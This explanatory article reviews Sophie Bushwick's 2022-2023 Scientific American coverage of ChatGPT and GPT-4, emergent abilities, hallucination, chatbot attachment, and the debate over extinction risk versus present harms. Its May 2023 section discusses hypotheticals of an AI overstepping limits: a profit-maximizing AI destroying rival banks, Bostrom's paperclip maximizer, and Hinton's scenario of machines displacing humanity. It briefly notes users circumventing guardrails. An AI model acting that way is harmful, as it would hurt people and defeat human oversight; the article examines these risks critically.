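# Sophie Bushwick's reporting on generative AI and AI risk at Scientific American

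## Sophie Bushwick's career and AI coverage

Sophie Bushwick is a science journalist and editor based in New York. She was technology editor at Scientific American, an American popular science magazine, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Over the next year she explained ChatGPT and its rivals to a general audience in articles and on Tech, Quickly, the technology edition of the magazine's Science Quickly podcast.

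Those pieces show how a major science magazine described chatbots in the first year that most people had heard of them. In a May 2023 episode, Bushwick treated scams, propaganda and lost careers as more immediate worries than human extinction. A reader at the end of 2026 can compare that ranking with three and a half years of events.

### Career

Bushwick majored in physics. In *Science Journalist Shares Her Love of Physics*, a short memoir for the American Physical Society's newsletter, Bushwick (2011) wrote that she chose journalism partly because it irritated her when people said they could never understand physics, and she got into the habit of trying to change their minds. While her classmates applied to graduate school, she applied for a Mass Media Fellowship from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which places fellows at a media outlet for a summer. The American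 Physical Society sponsored her place, and she spent the summer of 2011 at Scientific American, where she worked on news stories, blog posts, podcasts and picture galleries for the website. She then began freelancing.

The next few years are hard to date because biographies name Discover, Gizmodo and Popular Science as earlier employers or outlets without giving years. Discover still lists posts by Bushwick on subjects such as droplets that dance around a hot surface and the airports most likely to spread a pandemic. Scientific American has short audio reports by Bushwick from before 2019 on revived Antarctic moss, hangovers and mice that dislike the smell of male researchers. According to WPR, the Wisconsin public radio network, Bushwick was a senior editor at Popular Science who ran the website's do-it-yourself section and produced a section of the print magazine. Bushwick's preview of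 the 2018 Maker Faire, in the Popular Science archive, places Bushwick at the magazine that year.

Bushwick probably returned to Scientific American in early 2019. *Rising High*, Bushwick's article for the magazine on yeast engineered to make cannabis compounds, covers a study that Nature published in February 2019. A steady run of Bushwick's technology stories in the magazine's archive starts soon afterwards with a piece on how France could rebuild Notre-Dame, which burned that April. Bushwick could have written the yeast article as a freelancer, so the exact start date of the job is uncertain. By September 2022 Bushwick was the magazine's technology editor and spoke in that role at ONA22, the Online News Association's conference. Bushwick signed a May 2023 newsletter as "Associate Editor, Technology" and was "tech editor" on the podcast that July, but these were most likely two names for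 the same job.

Bushwick's departure from Scientific American is easier to date. In *The Top Science News Stories of 2023*, a year-end broadcast of the public radio program Science Friday, host Charles Bergquist congratulated Bushwick on an upcoming job as senior news editor at New Scientist in New York. An older biography on the program's site, shown with segments from early 2024, lists Bushwick in that post. The current biography describes Bushwick as a freelance science journalist and editor in New York and gives no date for the departure from New Scientist.

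Bushwick covered AI well before ChatGPT. In 2019 and early 2020 she wrote about a US government test of facial recognition algorithms, some of which were up to 100 times better at identifying white faces, and about a study in which algorithms were only slightly better than people at predicting which criminals would reoffend. Her 2022 stories in the Scientific American archive cover a program that beat human champions at the racing game Gran Turismo, a hospital algorithm that cut sepsis deaths by nearly 20 percent, and surveillance, both in Iran and through Americans' own phones. Each of those AI systems did one job. Bushwick usually asked how they affected the people they were used on, and she continued to do so when she covered chatbots.

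### Terms and events of the first year

Generative AI means programs that produce text, images, audio, video or code in response to a request. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write and converse. ChatGPT is a chat interface to such a model. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents with confidence, sometimes with an invented source. Guardrails are limits a developer builds into a model so that it refuses harmful requests, such as requests for instructions to build a bomb.

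In the July 2023 podcast episode *Should We Care About AI's Emergent Abilities?*, Bushwick and George Musser, a contributing editor at the magazine, discussed skills that AI models show although nobody explicitly trained them for those skills. Musser noted that "emergent" can also refer to skills that appear simply because a model has grown very large. Bushwick brought up critics of the term, who think the training data already contained whatever the model seemed to have worked out.

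Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI with the range and flexibility of human intelligence. Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. Present harms are damage from AI already in use, such as false information, scams, bias and lost work.

ChatGPT seemed like little more than a toy when it came out in November 2022, Mathew Ingram recalled in *ChatGPT, artificial intelligence, and the news* in the Columbia Journalism Review, but it soon set off a wide debate. By 14 March 2023, OpenAI was demonstrating a stronger model, GPT-4, which Capelouto (2023) described in *OpenAI's GPT-4 demo shows it can do some truly impressive things*. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and a number of AI scientists then signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development. In *What You Need to Know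 about GPT‑4*, an April podcast episode, Bushwick and Harper reported that some AI ethicists said such letters hype the technology by making it seem more powerful than it is. Other researchers wanted developers to address existing problems first, including hallucinations and secrecy about training data. By mid-May, Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped develop the training technique behind these models, had left Google and was warning that AI might displace humanity, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had testified before Congress. The argument over extinction and present harms continued alongside a commercial race. By early October, according to Scientific American's *The State of Large Language Models* (2023), ChatGPT could process images and audio, Google had put its Bard chatbot into Gmail and Google Docs, and Meta had launched a set of AI characters.

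### Whose opinion is it?

Bushwick's pieces vary a good deal by form in how much of her own opinion they contain. In her news articles, most of the judgments come from outside experts. For *What the New GPT-4 AI Can Do*, published by Scientific American in March 2023, she quoted an English professor who studies writing and computation, a language researcher and the author Gary Marcus, and never used the first person. Some sentences in the article are unattributed, such as the warning that smarter chatbots can cause harm. Bushwick wrote these as a reporter stating what the magazine considered settled, so they are weaker evidence of her personal views than a remark on the podcast.

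Bushwick interviewed the economist Joseph Stiglitz for Scientific American's *Unregulated AI Will Worsen Inequality, Warns Nobel-Winning Economist Joseph Stiglitz*, and the argument in it is his. For Scientific American's *ChatGPT Explains Why AIs like ChatGPT Should Be Regulated*, Bushwick and Madhusree Mukerjee, then a senior editor, had ChatGPT write an editorial about its own regulation and printed the result with a warning about its accuracy. RightsTech (2022) then excerpted several sentences of the editorial under the same title but without the warning, so the headline was the only sign that a program had written them.

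Bushwick gives opinions mainly on the podcast, where they are also easiest to credit to the wrong person because the hosts swap roles. Multimedia editor Kelso Harper in April and producer Tulika Bose in May asked most of the questions, and Bushwick answered. In July, Bushwick asked most of the questions and Musser answered. Harper asked whether programs like GPT-4 could develop into AGI, and Bushwick said: "I don't think this type of model is going to turn into AGI." Three months later, Bushwick asked Musser nearly the same question, and Musser answered "absolutely", adding that language models alone would not qualify. Musser's answer is not evidence that Bushwick had changed their mind.

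A host asks some questions only for the listener's benefit and others to pass on someone else's objection. Bushwick asked Musser to confirm that the T in GPT stands for "transformer", four months after spelling out the abbreviation in the GPT-4 report. When Bushwick told Musser about the critics of emergent abilities, Bushwick was relaying their doubts, having said at the start of the same episode that those abilities were the one thing about language models that "consistently impresses me".

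Bushwick's first-person statements are a safer guide to her own views. In the May episode, *Why We're Worried about Generative AI*, she and Bose also played recordings of Altman and Hinton, who were expressing their own fears. Bushwick then gave her view, using phrases such as "for me" and "I worry less about". The October episode has fewer such statements, at least at the start, where Bushwick and Lauren Leffer, the magazine's tech reporting fellow, took turns describing the newest chatbot features.

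Bushwick also wrote introductions for the magazine's newsletter. Bushwick (2023), in *Why We're Worried about Generative AI*, the edition of 23 May, opened with a fake photograph of an explosion at the Pentagon, "perhaps the first AI-generated image to impact the stock market", then discussed Google's plans to put generative AI into search and office software. Bushwick signed the introduction, so its worried tone is Bushwick's. The same edition promoted a piece by Thaddeus L. Johnson and Natasha N. Johnson on police facial recognition and racial profiling, and another by Pawan Jain on the perils of trading stocks with ChatGPT. Neither piece can count as Bushwick's argument, though readers saw both on the same screen as the introduction.

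Bushwick had more freedom to choose the subject on radio. Science Friday (2023) lists Bushwick as a guest host that year, for a segment about chickens. On the December broadcast, Bergquist admitted being nearly sick of AI headlines and asked for something listeners might have missed. Bushwick picked animal communication. Small sensors can record signals that people can't perceive, and researchers use machine learning to connect those signals with what bats or bees are doing. In a more recent study, researchers tried to read pain in cats' faces.

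Bushwick often returned to that subject. Not counting a year-end rerun, three of the AI entries that Scientific American lists for 2023 concern animals. In late 2022, Bushwick had also written a list of ten ways people used AI for good. The chatbot episodes alone give a gloomier impression of Bushwick's attitude to AI than the full body of work supports.

### Main AI pieces, December 2022 to the end of 2023

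The magazine's author archive lists her work in reverse chronological order without dates. Most of the dates here come from newsletters, remarks within the episodes and coverage elsewhere. For example, Euronews (2023) reported on the Stiglitz interview on 3 August. The February date below is inferred from the article's place in the archive, between two stories about that month's Chinese spy balloon.

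| Date | Piece | Form |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | *ChatGPT Explains Why AIs like ChatGPT Should Be Regulated* | Interview with the program, with Madhusree Mukerjee |
| February 2023 | *How Scientists Are Using AI to Talk to Animals* | Interview with the researcher Karen Bakker |
| March 2023 | *What the New GPT-4 AI Can Do* | News article |
| April 2023 | *What You Need to Know about GPT‑4* | Podcast with Kelso Harper |
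| May 2023 | *Why We're Worried about Generative AI* | Podcast with Tulika Bose, and a newsletter introduction |
| July 2023 | *Should We Care About AI's Emergent Abilities?* | Podcast with George Musser |
| August 2023 | *Unregulated AI Will Worsen Inequality* | Interview with Joseph Stiglitz |
| October 2023 | *The State of Large Language Models* | Podcast with Lauren Leffer |
| Autumn 2023 | *Generative AI Models Are Sucking Up Data from All Over the Internet* | Podcast |

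Other 2023 entries cover people who form relationships with chatbots, the fears of striking actors, the Luddites, and how image generators turn noise into pictures.

No new AI piece by Bushwick from 2024 has turned up at Scientific American. The newest entry in the archive is the rerun about talking to animals, which is consistent with a move to New Scientist at the turn of the year. Bushwick continued to cover AI on the radio. Science Friday's older biography lists an early 2024 segment on Sora, OpenAI's text-to-video generator, in which a security expert discussed the risk of realistic fake videos in an election year.

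## How Bushwick explained ChatGPT and GPT-4

### December 2022: an interview with the program

ChatGPT wrote most of Bushwick's first article about it. In a short introduction, Bushwick and Mukerjee cautioned that the program could not think for itself. Below that, they printed its editorial, its replies to six follow-up questions, and a joke.

The editorial was fluent but vague. It called for some regulation but not too much, and concluded that the right amount would depend on the risks. It named no law, country or incident. The editors called it "thoughtful-sounding".

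In follow-up questions, the editors asked whether ChatGPT could spread misinformation, and the reply was yes, with fake news articles and impersonation as examples. They then asked about accidental misinformation, and how they could be sure of getting correct instructions for changing a light bulb. The reply began by calling it unlikely that ChatGPT would "intentionally" spread misinformation, and the editors inserted a note that the program might be contradicting its previous answer. A generous reader can reconcile the two replies, since the first concerned people who use the program to deceive and the second concerned the program's own intentions. But a person with a settled view would probably have drawn that distinction. ChatGPT produced a plausible reply to each question, with no guarantee that the replies would agree.

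The interview was less useful for explaining how ChatGPT works, because the program wrote about itself the same way it wrote about anything else, by predicting text. When the editors asked what material it had drawn on, it cited general information from OpenAI. The editors also shortened many replies because they were long and repetitive. This made the interview easier to read but hid one of the program's most obvious faults, even though one reply listed repetition as a sign of machine-written text.

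For the joke, the editors asked for a film-noir gangster AI who threatens to take a journalist's job. The gangster boasted of having no biases to worry about, a few paragraphs after the same program had produced a warning about biased training data.

### March 2023: what GPT-4 could do

For the GPT-4 article, Bushwick relied on people who had watched or tested the new model. The biggest change was that GPT-4 accepted images as well as text. Annette Vee, the English professor, watched a demonstration in which it explained why a picture was funny, which ChatGPT could not do. In the same demonstration, an OpenAI employee sketched a simple website and GPT-4 wrote working code for it. Jonathan May, a language researcher at the University of Southern California, found the site very simple but close to the drawing. Bushwick also reported that Be My Eyes, an app for blind and visually impaired people,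 had added GPT-4 to describe users' surroundings.

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 reached human-level scores on many tests, including a simulated bar exam, but did poorly on English language and literature exams. Bushwick said on the April podcast that it scored in the 90th percentile on the simulated bar exam.

May's own tests were small but independent. He asked both models for a laboratory name that would describe his research and spell out CUTE LAB NAME. GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, failed. GPT-4 produced a name that began "Computational Understanding and Transformation of Expressive Language Analysis" and ended in "Machine Education", but it had one letter too many. May said he had seen worse. When he asked GPT-4 for a Petrarchan sonnet, it wrote a Shakespearean one.

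Bushwick called the sonnet problem easy to fix, because the program "can learn from everything that unofficial testers enter into the system." This could mislead readers, because the model doesn't revise itself after each chat, although a company can use old conversations to train a later version. Musser gave a better explanation in *How AI Knows Things No One Told It*, the Scientific American article behind the July podcast episode. The network's internal connections are fixed by the time a user types a question, Musser wrote, though the model can still adapt to examples within that conversation.

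OpenAI published no details of GPT-4's size, hardware, training data or training method, citing competition and safety. Bushwick treated this mainly as a sign of commercial rivalry. The secrecy also made GPT-4's abilities harder to judge, because outsiders could not check whether an answer that looked original was already in the training data.

The article ended with warnings from Vee and Marcus. Vee said that GPT-4 imitates human reasoning well enough to fool people but does not reason in any similar way. Marcus called such models powerful but reckless, and predicted that hallucination and a poor grasp of the physical world would limit their usefulness "somewhat". Later models were much more capable than the GPT-4 that Marcus had in mind. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a research survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), cites a score of 87.7 percent for OpenAI's o3 on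 PhD-level science questions, higher than human experts score. Many people used chatbots despite the flaws. A podcast episode that KQED published cites a Pew study in which about half of American adults had used one.

### How a model produces text

Bushwick explained language models in pieces, over several articles and episodes, and Musser supplied more of the mechanism in July. Put together, the process goes like this:

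1. Developers build a neural network, a program with a structure loosely inspired by the brain. Its behavior depends on a very large number of adjustable connections.
2. They show it part of a text, and it assigns a probability to every possible next word. (In practice the units are often fragments of words.) They then adjust the connections so that the word that really came next becomes more probable, and repeat this over an enormous amount of text.
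3. The network's design, called a transformer, uses the surrounding words to work out what each word means in context.
4. Developers train the model further on dialogue, with human testers, so that it answers a question instead of merely continuing it.
5. When a user types something, the model calculates probabilities for the next word, selects one, adds it to the text and starts again.

The penalty in the second step is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct word, so a low probability brings a large penalty. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, while a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Musser called this training a very demanding exercise, because anyone who had to finish half-written sentences all day would need to learn grammar and then facts about the world.

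The same procedure can produce false statements that read fluently. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to "Canberra" as the capital of Australia and 0.2 to "Sydney". If it selects "Sydney", the sentence is just as grammatical and reads just as confidently. The model then continues from that error, and the most likely continuation may be an invented detail that supports it. May told Bushwick that the models do not consult a database of answers. Their information can also be out of date. When he asked GPT-4 about itself, the answer he got was that GPT-4 did not exist and that the model was GPT-3.

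Image generators work differently from the language model behind ChatGPT. In the magazine's October 2023 issue, Bushwick, Twombly and Hobbs published *See How AI Generates Images from Text*, an illustrated explainer on diffusion models, which the most popular image generators used at the time. Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art* compares the method to ink spreading through water. During training, an algorithm gradually turns pictures into random noise, and the system learns to reverse each step. It can then turn new random noise into a new picture.

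### Emergent abilities

On the April podcast, Bushwick gave translation and arithmetic as examples of emergent abilities, and added that other models had shown such abilities once they became large enough. She combined the two meanings of "emergent" that Musser separated in July, which face different objections.

Musser's first example of a skill GPT-4 had not been trained in was drawing a unicorn. A researcher had asked for the drawing, which GPT-4 could produce only by writing code in a graphics language. The researcher was almost certainly Sébastien Bubeck of Microsoft, who tells the same story in *What Would the Chatbot Say?* in Communications of the ACM. Bubeck thought the drawing looked terrible, and took that as evidence that GPT-4 had not copied it from the internet. This is suggestive, but GPT-4 could have copied a crude drawing, and OpenAI had not disclosed the training data.

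Bushwick pressed Musser for an ability that he could not trace to the training data. Musser conceded that one can always trace a response back to the data, but said he was impressed by how the models combined things. His article had a better answer, in which the philosopher Raphaël Millière gave GPT a program for calculating the 83rd Fibonacci number, in a sequence where each number is the sum of the previous two. GPT worked out the correct result. It gave the wrong number when Millière asked for it directly, so it had probably not memorized the answer. Other researchers confirmed the ability but found that it failed on harder calculations.

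Musser's second podcast example, the board game Othello, is even stronger because the researchers controlled all the training data. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves. Othello players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap and flip at least one of the opponent's discs, so the set of legal moves keeps changing. The model saw only the names of squares, such as A4, and never a board or a rule. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, its preferred next move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. The researchers then removed all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves and retrained the model. The error rate was 0.02 percent, so memorized games could not explain the result.

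Next they looked inside the model with a probe, a much smaller network that predicts from the model's internal activity whether each square is empty, black or white. At the best layer the probe was wrong 1.7 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent for the same kind of probe on an untrained model. Finally, they altered the internal activity so that the probe classified one disc as the opposite color, and the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. This last experiment matters most because it shows that the model used the information about the board.

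Musser overstated the result a little. On the podcast he said the model was "actually understanding the game", and his article called it a nearly perfect player. But Li and colleagues trained it to predict legal moves, not to win, and the 20 million games contained no strategy. Later work has still supported the main finding. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) identified a simpler internal code for the board in the same model, and *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) concluded that models trained on Othello learn the game's structure and don't merely memorize patterns.

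These experiments do not refute Bushwick's April view that GPT-4 has no mind behind it. But she had also said that it was "just good at putting out words that sound like they might be true", which does not adequately describe a model that keeps track of a board it was never shown. By May, she was telling listeners that models might be building an internal picture of the physical world to solve some problems.

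The other meaning of emergence concerns model size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it from the small ones. Arithmetic was a standard example. Berti and colleagues describe tests of three-digit addition in which a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) scored 1 percent, one with 13 billion scored 8 percent, and one with 175 billion scored 80 percent.

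In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo attributed the apparent suddenness of new abilities to scoring. If a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, a model that gets more and more digits right will seem to learn addition all at once. When the researchers gave partial credit, the improvement looked gradual. This weakens Bushwick's arithmetic example of sudden ability but not the Othello result, which didn't depend on a sudden jump.

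Berti and colleagues were not persuaded that the jumps disappear. The correct answer to 4237 + 5487 is 9724, and the partial-credit score counts 2724 as having only one small error, even though it is off by 7,000. They also describe work from 2026 in which researchers trained 200 to 250 small models at each size, with different random starting points. Near the critical size, models tended either to fail or to succeed, and the share that succeeded rose smoothly with size. A single model could therefore jump even though the odds of success changed gradually. Another group compared thousands of models on twelve common tests and found no sharp jumps, but the dispute is still open.

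### Hallucination and its later record

In the April episode, Bushwick and Harper discussed two people defamed by hallucinations. Bushwick described the first as a law professor in California. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that the professor sexually harassed a student, and it cited a news article that did not exist. The details match the case of Jonathan Turley, who teaches at George Washington University in Washington, D.C. The mention of California probably comes from Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA, whose question to ChatGPT produced the accusation.

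The second was an Australian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as sentenced to prison for bribery. The man, Brian Hood, was a mayor in Victoria who had helped to expose the bribery. Bushwick said he planned to sue ChatGPT, but the defendant would have been OpenAI. Hood later dropped the plan. Both stories support the point about real-world consequences, even though one has the wrong location and the other never became a court case.

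In May, Bushwick told Bose that hallucination seemed to become less common in more advanced models but was "always going to be a possibility", so people could never really trust a model's answers.

The first part has held up, at least by OpenAI's account. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in Harvard's Misinformation Review, notes that OpenAI described GPT-5 in August 2025 as significantly less likely to hallucinate than earlier models, but adds that performance remained uneven across tasks. It also supports Bushwick's view of the future, arguing that hallucinations will persist as long as models work by predicting the next token. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, a September 2026 audit of question answering by the flagship models of six companies, includes one case of fabrication, which shows that the problem still exists but not how common it is.

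"Always" is harder to defend in principle. A program could avoid most false statements by declining to answer whenever it is unsure, though it would be less useful, and future systems may not depend so heavily on predicting text. But Bushwick was right about the models people used between 2023 and 2026. Her conclusion about trust goes further than the evidence supports. People rely on doctors, maps and encyclopedias that are occasionally wrong, and how much they should rely on a chatbot depends on how often it errs and how easily they can check its answers. Rare errors are dangerous too, because people stop checking for them.

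### Trust and attachment

Bushwick made a similar point in April with a comparison to GPS. When navigation devices were new, drivers who knew the way still took wrong turns because they followed the device's directions, and Harper added that some drove into lakes. Bushwick thought people trust machines more when they empathize with them, and that more humanlike text would therefore have more influence. She mentioned a recent study of moral judgments as evidence.

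That study was almost certainly Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl's *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023). In December 2022, the researchers asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for and sometimes against, and they kept three answers of each kind. Each participant read one of these answers before judging one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the first, they could switch a runaway trolley onto a track where it would kill one person instead of five. In the second, they could stop it only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge. The researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT in half of the 24 experimental conditions and to a "moral advisor" in the other half.

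The advice changed people's judgments in both versions, and in the bridge version it reversed the majority view. Yet 80 percent said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. Bushwick summarized this accurately. The study's main weakness is its sample. The researchers recruited 1,851 Americans but analyzed only the 767 who correctly remembered both the advice and its source. They had planned this exclusion in advance, but people who read more carefully may also be easier to sway.

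The study supports Bushwick's conclusion better than her explanation. The advice had almost the same effect whether or not participants knew that it came from a chatbot, so special faith in machines can't have been the main cause. People found the arguments persuasive and did not discount them for coming from a program. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports a similar result from two studies with 1,925 participants. ChatGPT's advice influenced people about as much as an expert's, and those who were more afraid of making a wrong decision were more susceptible, regardless of how much they trusted AI. But the advice did not affect every kind of decision. Bushwick's next suggestion, that chatbots could influence how people vote, remains plausible, but neither study tested it.

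Bushwick covered a more personal kind of trust in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots and the Humans Who Love Them*, another spring 2023 episode. Her guests, Anna Oakes and Diego Senior, had made Radiotopia's *Bot Love*, a podcast about people who form deep bonds with chatbots, many of them from the company Replika. Bushwick was struck that when one bot forgot something it was supposed to know, its user corrected it and carried on. Oakes thought such corrections could even strengthen the bond, because users felt they were helping the bot grow.

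Bushwick asked whether a bot needed generative AI to hold people's attention. Senior said no, but added that once one company offered it, the others would have to follow. There is historical support for Senior's answer. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, an article on the moral judgments of language models, cites the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's observation that people overestimate even the simplest humanlike programs.

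Most of the users Oakes met knew they were talking to software but loved their bots anyway, and some resented the company when an update made a bot worse. This complicates Bushwick's earlier argument, since people can evidently become attached to a chatbot without believing that it thinks as they do. Oakes started out skeptical but softened after talking to dozens of users, most of whom were enthusiastic. But people who agree to discuss a relationship on a podcast are probably happier with it than most. Oakes worried that a bot could comfort someone in grief but leave them lonelier in the long run, because real people would not measure up to a perfect companion.

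Later coverage returned to that worry. The Ryan Institute on Complexity at Northwestern University spent part of a podcast episode on the danger of chatbots that never push back. In a segment on companion chatbots, Science Friday said they might ease loneliness but warned that they can encourage dangerous behavior, especially in children and teenagers, whom Bushwick and her guests had not discussed.

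## Extinction risk and present harms in the spring 2023 podcasts

Bushwick gave her fullest account of AI risk in two episodes of Tech, Quickly. In April 2023 she dismissed the idea that models like GPT-4 would become AGI. In May she discussed human extinction at greater length and was less dismissive, though she still put it last on her list of worries.

### April 2023: the pause letter and AGI

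The open letter's signatories asked for less than the April episode suggested. Bushwick and Harper played a news clip about a six-month pause on AI development, and Bushwick later described the letter in the same terms. The signatories wanted laboratories to pause only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, as Michigan Public (2023) reported, so companies could have kept their existing chatbots running and most AI research could have continued. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed in March, according to Goudarzi (2023) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. By the end of May the total had passed 30,000.

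Bushwick endorsed neither the letter nor the ethicists' complaint that it hyped the technology. The ethicists had a point, but a warning can make a product sound impressive and still be correct. A pause was also compatible with the more immediate fixes other researchers wanted, such as guardrails on chatbots before release. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the letter, explained on Science Friday his concerns about systems that people struggle to understand or control. Bushwick similarly complained that nobody could really "peek under the hood" of GPT-4 to find out where its abilities came from.

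Bushwick mentioned a paper that claimed to find "glimmers" of AGI in GPT-4, and said it had attracted a lot of criticism. She almost certainly meant *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, by Bubeck and his colleagues at Microsoft. She herself thought this type of model would not turn into AGI because "there's no mind behind it, just the illusion of one."

That reason doesn't support the prediction very well. AGI depends on what a system can do, and a program could match people across a wide range of tasks without having a mind. Bushwick made a similar distinction in May, when she said that an AI would not have to be sentient to reach "some pretty nasty conclusions".

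Musser gave better reasons for doubt in the July episode, although he thought some form of AGI was "definitely in the foreseeable future". One researcher had told him that AI at the level of a dog or a rat might arrive within five years. But Musser said that language models alone had no stable identity and could not keep learning as people do. He thought developers had basically solved language and would now add other components, such as symbolic reasoning and a sense of how objects fall and break. He saw the plug-ins that let ChatGPT search the web or run code as a step in that direction.

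Bushwick and Musser disagreed less than their answers suggest. Both doubted that a language model would become AGI by itself, but Musser was also thinking about larger systems built around one. He also shared her priorities, saying that before the "Skynet scenarios" there were more immediate questions about how the models work and about bias and misinformation.

### May 2023: four consequences

Bushwick and Bose organized the 19 May episode around four consequences of the rush to release generative AI. The first was a pair of faults built into language models, which hallucinate and can help people run scams, spread propaganda, harass someone or write malicious code. The second was the effect on jobs, and the third was the effect of AI-written answers on search and publishing. The fourth was the destruction of humanity, which Bushwick introduced as "the science fiction doomsday scenario".

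Bushwick's argument about misuse depended mostly on scale, since one person with a language model could scam thousands of people at once. Bose objected that companies released their models with guardrails. Bushwick replied that users had already found ways around them, and she expected the problem to grow once every word processor and web browser included AI.

She relied on Hinton for the extinction scenario. In the recording they played, he said it was quite conceivable that "humanity is just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". He argued that digital intelligence needs too much energy and careful manufacturing to evolve directly, so biological intelligence has to evolve first and build it. Digital intelligence can then, he said, absorb everything people have ever written, start to get direct experience of the world, and learn much faster than people do. He said it might keep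 people for a while to run the power stations, "but after that maybe not".

In his clip, Hinton explains how machines might overtake people, but not why they would then get rid of them. Bushwick partly fills that gap with an example in which someone tells an AI to maximize the amount of money a bank makes. The AI might decide that the best way is to destroy all the other banks, because customers would then have nowhere else to go. It could do this without hatred or ambition if it pursued its goal literally, had enough freedom to act, and had no limits on its methods. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made the same point years earlier with an imaginary AI that makes paperclips until it has used up everything else, including people.

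Bushwick's version is easier to believe than Bostrom's but makes a weaker case for extinction risk. The collapse of the banking system would be a disaster, but people would survive it. Bushwick didn't explain how an AI would gain the far greater power needed to cause extinction, or why people would fail to stop it. When Bose asked how likely the scenario was, Bushwick said she did not want to dismiss it as catastrophizing, since Hinton was an expert, but she gave no probability.

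Bushwick considered an AI catastrophe "less immediate" than an AI-powered scam or propaganda campaign, the loss of stable careers, or the ruin of the internet. She worried more that people would use AI against each other than that AI would harm them on its own.

The first of those statements is about timing, and a distant danger can still be more serious than an immediate one. Suppose the chance of extinction from AI were one in a thousand. With eight billion people alive, the expected loss would be eight million lives, far more harm than any scam could do. Someone could therefore accept Bushwick's order of urgency and still want governments to spend more on the distant danger. Her second statement comes closer to a judgment of seriousness, but she presented it as what worried her and never argued that extinction would matter less.

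Bose remarked that, put that way, the killer AI didn't sound quite so bad. Bushwick answered that stopping it would take some of the same measures as stopping the other harms: caution before release, limits on how people use the technology, and human oversight. This is the most practical part of her argument, because a government could act on it without first deciding how likely extinction is. The measures work better against some dangers than others. Testing before release can reveal that a model is useful to criminals or pursues goals destructively. Human oversight works well against a runaway banking program but poorly against fraud, because the person overseeing the AI is the one committing the fraud.

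### Hinton's warning and its critics

Eleven days after the episode, on 30 May, Hinton, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were among more than 350 people who signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi asked why companies kept releasing and improving a technology they found so frightening.

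Some signatories held views close to Bushwick's. The security expert Bruce Schneier explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had signed the statement although he did not think AI threatened human extinction. He had read it as comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, risks that deserve serious attention but not panic. News headlines about the statement focused on extinction, so readers could easily have assumed that every signatory agreed with Hinton.

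The sharpest opposition in Bushwick's own magazine came in August 2023 in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, an opinion article by Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Scientific American also printed it in February 2024 as *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*. Bushwick had no part in writing it, and it ends with a note that its views are not necessarily the magazine's.

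Hanna and Bender argued that the real dangers of AI were the ones already hurting people, including wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing and health care. They accused companies of using talk of extinction to steer regulators toward imaginary problems, and called the voluntary commitments that AI executives made to President Biden in summer 2023 "toothless". They also cited the *Sparks* paper as an example of junk science, and objected that nobody could test OpenAI's claims about GPT-4 while its training data stayed secret. They said language models could not understand or reason, and compared them to an enormous Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers to questions.

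Bushwick agreed with a good deal of this. She also doubted the *Sparks* paper, and in April she too had said that GPT-4 didn't know what it was saying. They disagreed mainly about whether attention to extinction came at the expense of real victims. Hanna and Bender thought it did, while Bushwick thought some precautions would serve both causes. Where that is true, it weakens Hanna and Bender's objection. Requiring companies to test language models before release, for example, could reveal risks of both fraud and catastrophe. But it would do nothing for someone arrested because of a faulty face match, or for a worker whose scheduling software leaves hours out of their pay. Hanna and Bender cared a great deal about such cases, and the precautions that serve both causes mostly don't address them.

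Hanna and Bender had not changed their minds by May 2026. On their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Hanna said that Hinton and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had "gotten lost in the sauce". Bender criticized a speaker for describing a frightening possibility and then claiming it was already happening. That is a fair objection to some warnings, but Hinton mostly avoided this error in his 2023 clip, since he called the outcome "conceivable" and ended on a "maybe".

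### AGI by the end of 2026

Bushwick's prediction about AGI now looks much less certain. AI systems have solved major open problems in mathematics, which requires long chains of correct steps that nobody had written down before. This is very hard to reconcile with Hanna and Bender's claim that language models cannot reason, unless reasoning is defined as requiring conscious understanding. But mathematics is only one field, and AGI requires the full range of human abilities.

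Whether Bushwick was wrong also depends on what she meant by "this type of model". Newer systems still have a language model at their core, but developers now train them extensively by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, let them work at length before they respond, and connect them to other software. Bushwick was right if she meant GPT-4 and close copies of it. If she meant everything that developers would build from language models, she was far too confident, and Musser's picture of a language model with other components attached has proved more accurate.

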